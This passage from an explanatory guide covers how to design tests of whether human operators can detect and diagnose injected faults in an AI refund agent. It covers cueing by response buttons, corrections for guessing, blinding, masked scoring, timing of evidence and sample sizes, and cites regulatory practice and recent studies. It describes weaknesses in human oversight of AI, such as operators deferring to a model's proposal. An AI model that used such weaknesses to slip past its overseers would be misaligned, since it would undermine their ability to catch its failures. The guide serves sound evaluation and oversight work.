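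### When the options name the fault

If the evaluators replace "roll back" with a more helpful button, "restore the current policy", an operator who has noticed nothing learns from the button that the agent may not be using the current policy. The operator can then compare the purchase date with the rules in a few seconds. They only have to recognise the fault in a list, which is easier than working it out from the agent's decisions.

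Examiners call this cueing. Medical students tend to score higher when they choose from a list than when they write their own answer, most likely because the list reminds them of something they would not have thought of. In *Quality determination of assessment items*, ACER, an Australian educational research organisation, calls a correct answer from a student who lacks the knowledge a "false-positive response" and holds that it invalidates the assessment. The same applies to a wrong answer from a student who has the knowledge. A closed list can cause that too, for example if an operator correctly identifies the old policy but finds no button that seems to fit.

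Exams are an imperfect guide to the size of the cueing effect in oversight. A student knows that every question has an answer, but an operator may not know that anything is wrong, so a revealing list can help the operator notice a fault as well as diagnose it. This would make cueing a bigger problem in oversight tests than in exams. However, an exam tests many separate facts, while an experienced operator may already have the common faults in mind, so a list may help the operator less.

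The law students' results suggest that a list can help people find faults, though they do not isolate its effect. Students without the AI assistant rejected 73% of the cases whose defects should have ruled out a judgment. In a sample of 92 real requests, the court had rejected none of the six with such defects. Worledge and colleagues note that their website took students through an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and that this may itself have raised accuracy. The students also had ten minutes for each case instead of about four.

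A cue is legitimate if operators also have it at work. If the refund agent's real control panel has a button marked "restore the current policy", removing it would make the test harder than the job. But if the test keeps the button, the evaluators can claim only that operators find this fault with the help of that panel. They cannot expect the same success with a fault that has no button.

### Guessing from a short list

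A short list also rewards operators who have no idea. If an operator chooses at random among four equally likely options, and one of them is right in each trial, the chance of getting at least 5 of 12 right is

P(5 or more) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 12, ≈ 0.16.

The outside operators' five plainly right answers are therefore weak evidence that they understood anything. Even the probability of getting at least six right by guessing is 0.054, and for at least seven it is 0.014. If operators realise that every trial contains a failure, they can rule out "approve", and the probability of guessing at least five right answers rises to 0.37.

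There is a simple correction for guessing. Suppose operators know the answer in a share p of trials and otherwise choose evenly among k options. Their expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/k, which gives

p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With a score of 5/12 and four options, p is 22%, about half of the reported 42%.

The correction is accurate only if operators who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options. Operators who are unsure probably favour "escalate", because it looks responsible. They may also repeat the same choice. If "roll back" is right in every trial, an operator who picks a button at random and presses it all 12 times has a one-in-four chance of a perfect score, and the formula would count that as full knowledge. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using faults that call for different responses, but asking operators what they think is wrong gives better evidence than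 a formula.

### Diagnosis first, then action

The refund evaluators could separate what operators worked out from what the list told them by running every trial in the same order:

1. The operator sees the agent's proposed decision and the usual records, without any response buttons.
2. The operator answers the question "What, if anything, is wrong, and why?" in their own words. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer.
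3. The software saves the answer with the time and locks it.
4. The buttons appear. They are the same in every trial, clean or not: "no fault, approve", "block", "roll back", "escalate" and "cannot tell".
5. The operator chooses one and gets no feedback until the session ends.
6. An adjudicator scores the written answer without seeing which button the operator pressed, and software scores the button against the registered key.

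Locking the answer prevents an operator who reads "roll back" from returning to the text and adding that the configuration looks old. Keeping the buttons the same in every trial prevents their wording from revealing which fault is present. The "no fault" option tells operators that clean trials are possible. A "cannot tell" option would also have made the four escalations easier to interpret, since "escalate" would then mean that the operator believes something is wrong and wants a supervisor to deal with it. The registration has to specify how "cannot tell" is scored and what it does to the payment, such as putting it on hold.

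Suppose the evaluators repeat the 12 trials in this way, and the operators again roll back in five of them:

| | Rolled back | Did something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct written diagnosis | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No correct diagnosis | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Operators diagnosed the fault in 4 of 12 trials (33%), chose the best action in 5 (42%) and did both in 3 (25%). A single success rate would have hidden the three trials in which they got only one of the two right. In two of these, operators correctly rolled back without knowing what was wrong, perhaps because they guessed or because they roll back whenever they feel uneasy. In the third, an operator understood the fault but chose a weaker response, which points to a problem with the procedure or the training.

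The written question may raise the detection rate above what it would be at work, because an operator who has to say what, if anything, is wrong with each refund will check more carefully than one who can just click "approve". Evaluators can estimate this effect by leaving the question out of randomly chosen trials and checking whether operators approve more faulty refunds in those trials. If the system acts within seconds, evaluators may have to let the operator stop it first and explain why afterwards, but still before any list of causes or repairs appears.

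Free text also brings back the adjudicator's judgment, which the four buttons had almost removed. The registration can narrow that judgment by giving examples, such as accepting "it's using a 60-day return period" and rejecting "the policy looks off". Medical educators have tried a different compromise. In *Computerized long-menu questions as an alternative to open-ended questions in computerized assessment*, Schuwirth and colleagues (1996) describe a format in which students pick their answer from a long menu, designed to avoid both cueing and the difficulty of scoring free text by computer. A refund company could offer operators a searchable list of several hundred possible causes, most of which never occur in the test. Software could then score the diagnosis, though browsing the list would still give operators some help.

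## How to design a test that supports a claim of independent diagnosis

Locking an operator's written diagnosis before the buttons appear ensures that the operator did not get the diagnosis from the buttons. It does not help if the operator already knew the answer, and it does not make a builder's result representative of other people's results. Two US regulators have had rules about similar tests for years, one mainly to protect the independence of the people tested and the other mainly to keep the test secret.

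### What regulators ask for

Manufacturers of medical devices test whether the intended users can operate a device without dangerous mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on these tests is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). To minimise bias, the 2016 edition advised manufacturers not to use their own employees as participants in the final validation test unless all of the device's users are employees, such as specialised service staff. The August 2026 revision seems to have kept this advice. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, lists three changes, to the definitions, the documentation section and an appendix. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports no fundamental change in what the agency expects of validation tests.

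Much of the FDA's other advice is about making the test resemble real use. Manufacturers should recruit at least 15 people from each distinct group of users and train them roughly as real users would be trained. They should then wait an hour to a day or more before testing, because people forget. They should define success for each task in advance, and whoever runs the session should not influence the participants. The agency rules out asking participants to think aloud, because that does not reflect how people use a device. By that standard, asking refund operators "What, if anything, is wrong, and why?" makes the test less realistic, which is another reason to leave the question out of some trials.

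The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the operators of US power reactors, cannot exclude employees, because the candidates are the people who will run the plant. Since a rule change described in Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999), plants may write the licensing examinations themselves, but they must follow the NRC's standards (NUREG-1021), control access to the material, and submit every examination for approval. The federal regulation *§ 55.40 Implementation* (eCFR) requires the NRC to use the version of NUREG-1021 in effect six months before the examination, which prevents late changes to the criteria.

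In *§ 55.49 Integrity of examinations and tests*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also defines a compromised test as one where any activity, "regardless of intent", affected fair and consistent administration, or would have done so if nobody had detected it. Under that definition, neither good intentions nor catching a leak in time would be a defence. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, defended its email about undercover testers partly on the grounds that nobody had shown any harm. The refund company could adopt a rule similar to the commission's and discard any trial in which the operator had access to the fault beforehand, without having to prove that the operator used it.

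A claim of independent diagnosis needs the protections of both the FDA's rule about employees and the NRC's rule about integrity. The FDA's rule would still allow an outside participant who had been told the fault, and the NRC's rule could allow a builder who had not been told.

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. These abilities cover much of noticing and diagnosing failures, but the article does not require anyone to test overseers with injected failures or mention blinding or outside operators. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but does not specify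 who should operate the systems during the tests. The Act's closest rule on independence covers the daily use of remote biometric identification systems rather than their testing, and generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An agent that only decides refunds is probably not a high-risk system anyway, so the refund company would have to choose a rigorous test for its own reasons.

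### Choosing and sealing the faults

The company first forms a small group to choose the faults and write the answer key. Its members tell nobody else what they chose, and none of them will operate the agent, run a session or score an answer.

If the group picks faults by hand, it will probably pick ones that come easily to mind. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents respond to false information from their tools, avoided this. It listed between 105 and 203 candidate cases for each of four kinds of fault, fixed the order of each list, and worked down it until it had 30 usable cases of each kind. It chose the cases without looking at how the agents performed. The refund company could similarly list the policies, prices and account records its agent relies on, and draw from that list at random. To estimate the coincident-failure ratio, it should also add some of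 the builders' own past mistakes.

A usable fault must also be discoverable. He et al. admitted a case only after showing how the agent, with its normal tools and permissions, could see evidence against the false information before relying on it. The evidence had to come from an authoritative source, rest on information the injection had not altered, concern the same record at the relevant time, and be sufficient without anything that only the evaluators knew.

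The last condition is easy to break in the refund test. Suppose the policy page on the operator's screen and the agent both use the same policy file. Injecting the old policy then changes both, and an operator who looks up the rule will find that the agent is following it. The evaluators would record a miss, although the operator did the right thing. Someone in the group should therefore work through every trial on the operator's screen and write down the steps that expose the fault.

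The injected fault should be the only change to the case. If the file with the old refund policy also carries an old company logo, operators may learn to look for the logo instead of checking the policy. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) proposes pairs of cases that differ in exactly one fact, so that a different response is easier to attribute to that fact. Lavinda's pilot, which asked a chatbot to evaluate chemistry results, did not fully meet this standard because some of the altered cases differed in more than one way.

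### Operators, training and clean trials

The operators should have had no part in building the agent or designing the test, and they should resemble the people who will do the job, such as customer-service supervisors. They should take the company's normal course from its normal trainers, who should not know which faults the test will include, and then take the test at least a day later.

The test should include some types of fault that appear nowhere in the operators' course material, so the group that chooses the faults has to read that material. If operators diagnose 70% of the faults that resemble a training example and 30% of the others, the 30% is the better guide to how they would handle a failure that the company has not foreseen. An average of the two rates would depend mainly on how many faults of each kind the evaluators happened to include.

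Some operators may miss a fault because they do not know how to use the software. He et al. dealt with a similar problem by giving an agent a faulty task only if it had first solved the same task without the fault. A company can require operators to process a few routine refunds correctly before the test begins. The result then applies only to operators who passed this check, so the company should report how many did not.

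Each operator might face 40 trials, with faults in two to six of them and an average of four. The number should vary because an operator who knows there are exactly four faults can stop looking after the fourth. Operators know that the session may contain faults, but not how many or what type. No operator sees the same fault twice. A 10% failure rate is still higher than most companies would expect at work, so the evaluators have to use the false-alarm rate from the clean trials to correct the hit rate.

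Clean trials also need careful scoring. In Lavinda's pilot, the chatbot calculated the yield correctly for the sound case but also raised speculative concerns about it. Similarly, an operator might write "possible fraud" beside every clean refund and then approve it. Those approvals are not false alarms, but the same vague remark should not count as a diagnosis when a fault is present.

Lavinda's procedure also suggests a final round. After the last trial, evaluators could tell operators that some of the decisions they approved may have been faulty, and let them look again. Faults that operators diagnose only then are ones they could understand but had not noticed. In Lavinda's pilot, the chatbot first received a neutral request to evaluate the results, then was told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally had to check the results line by line. It detected three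 of five alterations at the first stage and the other two after the hint. The pilot had only six conversations, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Part of that improvement would come from having a second look, not from the hint. Lavinda points out that measuring the effect of the wording alone requires a fresh conversation. The equivalent for people is to give a randomly chosen group of operators the warning from the start.

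### Keeping the answers out of the session

Software loads the trials under code numbers, so the person in the room with the operator does not know which ones contain a fault. Only someone outside the session, with the authority to stop it, keeps a copy of the key to these numbers. Operators should have the same help they would have at work, but no more. The FDA allows a realistic telephone help line, provided that the assistant is not in the room and does not guide participants through the test. Refund operators could use the company's ordinary support chat if the person answering does not know about the faults.

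The software also has to record whether each fault took effect. In the study by He and colleagues, the injection worked in 1,189 of 1,191 runs, and they could identify the two exceptions.

Another source of answers is the AI system itself, since an oversight screen often shows the agent's explanation or a second model's warning. As Ghanem argues, a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. In *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), four reviewers looked for groups of innocuous details that together reveal something private, such as a juice box by the bed and a request for carbohydrate counts. For each of 200 documents, they first submitted their own answer, then saw an AI model's proposal and could revise. The scores, out of 100, penalise both missed groups and false reports:

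| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Reviewers before seeing the model's proposal | 23.0 |
| Reviewers after seeing it | 53.7 |
| The model alone | 60.1 |

The first answers show that most of the 53.7 came from the model. The reviewers mostly kept its proposals and seldom found what it had missed. If the researchers had collected only the final answers, the 53.7 might have looked like evidence of skilled reviewers.

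The benchmark's creators did all the human annotation, so they knew what kind of clue to look for. They still scored only 17 out of 100 for finding the groups they should have reported. Reviewers who know the type of fault can therefore do poorly at finding it, although outsiders might have scored better or worse.

Refund operators could likewise record a judgment before the agent's explanation appears, and then revise it. Like the written question, recording a first answer may make them more careful than they would be at work. It may also make them reluctant to change their minds, so the company should give some of them the ordinary screen for comparison.

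### Scoring masked records

Adjudicators have to know the fault to decide whether a diagnosis is correct, but they do not need to know whose diagnosis it is. In a study by He and colleagues, three reviewers practised on five runs and then independently assessed 120 others. They knew the injected fault but not which agent had produced the run, under which experimental condition, or how the software had labelled it. When all three gave the same label, the researchers accepted it. A fourth reviewer settled every disagreement, including two-to-one splits.

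The refund company should remove names, dates, the type of dashboard and remarks such as "when we wrote this part" from its records, then shuffle the records of all groups together. To limit the influence of hindsight, an adjudicator can write down what problem the operator's answer identifies before opening the key. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a comparable precaution in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* by withholding the expected label and the name of the edit from an AI model that judged edited cases.

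He and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Before the fourth reviewer intervened, kappa was 0.97 for whether the agent had relied on the false information and 0.81 for whether it had used the affected information at all, rightly or wrongly. Because agreement can differ between questions about the same records, evaluators should report it separately for detection and diagnosis.

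Software can score consistently and still be wrong. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong value. Their software recorded a check only if an agent repeated the same calculation, so it missed agents that replaced the wrong value with the right one and carried on. When people reviewed the records, the labels for checking were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29. The refund company would make the same mistake if it counted only clicks on the policy page as checking, because an experienced supervisor may know the policy by heart.

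### Whether the evidence arrived in time

Evaluators may want to say that operators approved a refund despite evidence that it was wrong. This is a stronger claim than saying that they approved it, because it is true only if the evidence was on their screen before they decided.

In one type of fault that He and colleagues studied, a booking system reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it had not. The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. Only those 17 runs support the claim that an agent ignored evidence. When the researchers removed a cue to look at the reservation again, the number of runs in which the evidence arrived in time fell from 54 of 115 to none.

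The refund company can make the same distinction by recording when each operator opens the purchase date and the current policy. Suppose operators miss 30 faults:

| When the operator had seen both the date and the policy | Misses | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before approving the refund | 12 | Interpreting the evidence |
| Only after approving it | 10 | Deciding too early |
| Never | 8 | Not looking, or not knowing where to look |

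All 30 are failures of oversight, since the evaluators confirmed beforehand that operators could find the evidence. But better training in the refund rules would mainly help with the first 12, while showing the date and the policy on the main screen might help with the other 18. An operator who has memorized the policy only needs to have seen the date, so a few of these cases will need a closer look.

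The same records can expose a leak. If an operator writes "it's using the old return period" without having seen the purchase date, they may have guessed, or someone may have told them.

### Checking whether the blinding held

After the last trial, and before anyone reveals the faults, the evaluators should ask each operator how many trials contained a fault, what kinds of fault they expected at the start, when they began to expect faults, and whether anyone had told them anything. The evaluators can also ask session staff to guess which trials were faulty, and adjudicators to guess which group each record came from.

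The adjudicators' guesses are the easiest to interpret. If half of 40 records come from in-house engineers and half from outsiders, an adjudicator who cannot tell them apart should classify about 20 correctly. The probability of getting 28 or more right by chance is below 1%, so such a score would suggest that the masking had failed, perhaps because engineers use different vocabulary. The company could then have someone rewrite the answers in neutral language before a new adjudicator scores them.

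Operators' guesses are harder to interpret because a good operator will know which trials were faulty from having diagnosed them. If the evaluators excluded everyone who guessed correctly, they would lose their best operators. They need to find out how each operator knew. "I checked the date and it was outside the 30 days" describes a diagnosis, while "Someone mentioned the return policy at lunch" describes a leak. The registration should state that only evidence of a leak leads to exclusion, and the evaluators should also report the result with the excluded operators left in. Operators may not admit to a leak, so answers that mention none are reassuring but not conclusive.

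### How many operators, and how many trials

The two refund engineers' 20 successes in 20 trials look like strong evidence of something, even if not of diagnosis. If the trials were independent, the lowest success rate reasonably compatible with a perfect score would be the rate L at which 20 successes in a row have a probability of 5%:

L²⁰ = 0.05, so L = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.86.

This is a one-sided 95% lower bound of 86%. But ten trials by one engineer are not independent of one another, because somebody who understands the policy screen will understand it every time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is 0 if trials by the same operator are no more alike than trials by different operators, and 1 if each operator always gets the same result. With m trials per operator, clustering reduces the information in the sample by a factor called the design effect:

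design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

If the ICC is 0.3, the design effect for ten trials each is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 20 trials are then equivalent to about 20/3.7 = 5.4 independent trials, and the lower bound falls to roughly 57%. If the ICC is 1, they are equivalent to two trials, and the bound is 22%. The evaluators cannot estimate the ICC from these data, because a perfect score has no variation. They would have to take it from a pilot or assume a value. The design effect is also a rough approximation when there are only two operators.

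New operators therefore add more information than extra trials with the same ones. The next table assumes 60 trials with a fault, an ICC of 0.3 and a measured detection rate of 60%:

| Operators | Faulty trials each | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 6 | ±39 points |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | ±24 points |
| 15 | 4 | 32 | ±17 points |
| 30 | 2 | 46 | ±14 points |
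| 60 | 1 | 60 | ±12 points |

The third row matches the redesigned test, in which 15 operators face 40 trials each. At two minutes per trial, a session takes 80 minutes, and the test also yields 540 clean trials. The margin is still wide. The FDA's minimum of 15 participants is better suited to finding problems than to estimating how common they are. If a confusing screen misleads one user in ten, the chance that it misleads at least one of 15 people is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

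To claim a detection rate of at least 90%, a company needs 29 successes in 29 independent trials, or more trials if operators miss any faults. With four faulty trials per operator and the same ICC, it needs 14 operators who together detect all 56 faults.

Trials are also clustered by fault. All 20 of the engineers' trials used the same outdated policy, so they provide a sample of only one fault for a claim about failures in general. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the defect. The refund company could spread its 60 faulty trials over 20 different faults, with three operators facing each, and calculate an interval that allows for both kinds of clustering. Adeniji and colleagues allowed for one kind by treating repeated attempts at the same arithmetic question as a group. A study by He and colleagues grouped related cases in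 a similar way, and cautions that an interval calculated from uniformly perfect or uniformly failed groups describes only those groups.

### If the team cannot recruit outsiders

A company with four employees may have nobody else to test, but it can still blind a colleague. One person chooses a fault, a second operates the agent without knowing what the fault is, and a third scores the masked answer. They can then swap roles and use new faults, though each of them will gradually learn what the others tend to choose. The company could also ask an engineer elsewhere to spend an afternoon reviewing its faults and scoring rules, much as the NRC lets plants write their own examinations but reviews each one.

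The report should describe both what the operators knew and what they had built. Suppose the three people who wrote the agent diagnose 7 of 12 faults without being told about them. The company can claim that "three of the agent's developers, who did not know which fault was present, diagnosed 7 of 12", but not that "human operators diagnose most failures". The narrower claim is still more informative about diagnosis than the 20 out of 20, because the developers had to find the faults themselves.

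For example, Lavinda openly states that the author scored the pilot without blinding, and it describes the six conversations as exploratory. If the company later borrows two supervisors from a customer, it should report their results separately. Two people are too few for a reliable percentage, but testing them may quickly show that nobody outside the company knows where to find the log.

### What to disclose

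Readers can judge an oversight test only if its report includes the following:

- the operators' jobs, their part in building the system, and who pays and manages them
- what the operators, session staff, adjudicators and analysts each knew about the faults, and when they learned it
- who chose the faults and how, and which types appeared in training
- the number of operators, and of faulty and clean trials for each
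- detection, diagnosis and the chosen response as separate results, for each type of fault, together with false alarms
- how often the evidence was on the screen before the operator decided
- every excluded operator or trial, including faults that failed to load and sessions that ended early
- what people guessed about the test, and any known or suspected leak
- how the margin of error allows for repeated trials by the same operator and repeated use of the same fault

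When software does the scoring, Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing the evidence behind each label, whether the question applied to that case, and any correction a person made. Their viewer keeps the original label beside the correction so readers can see how often the software was wrong.
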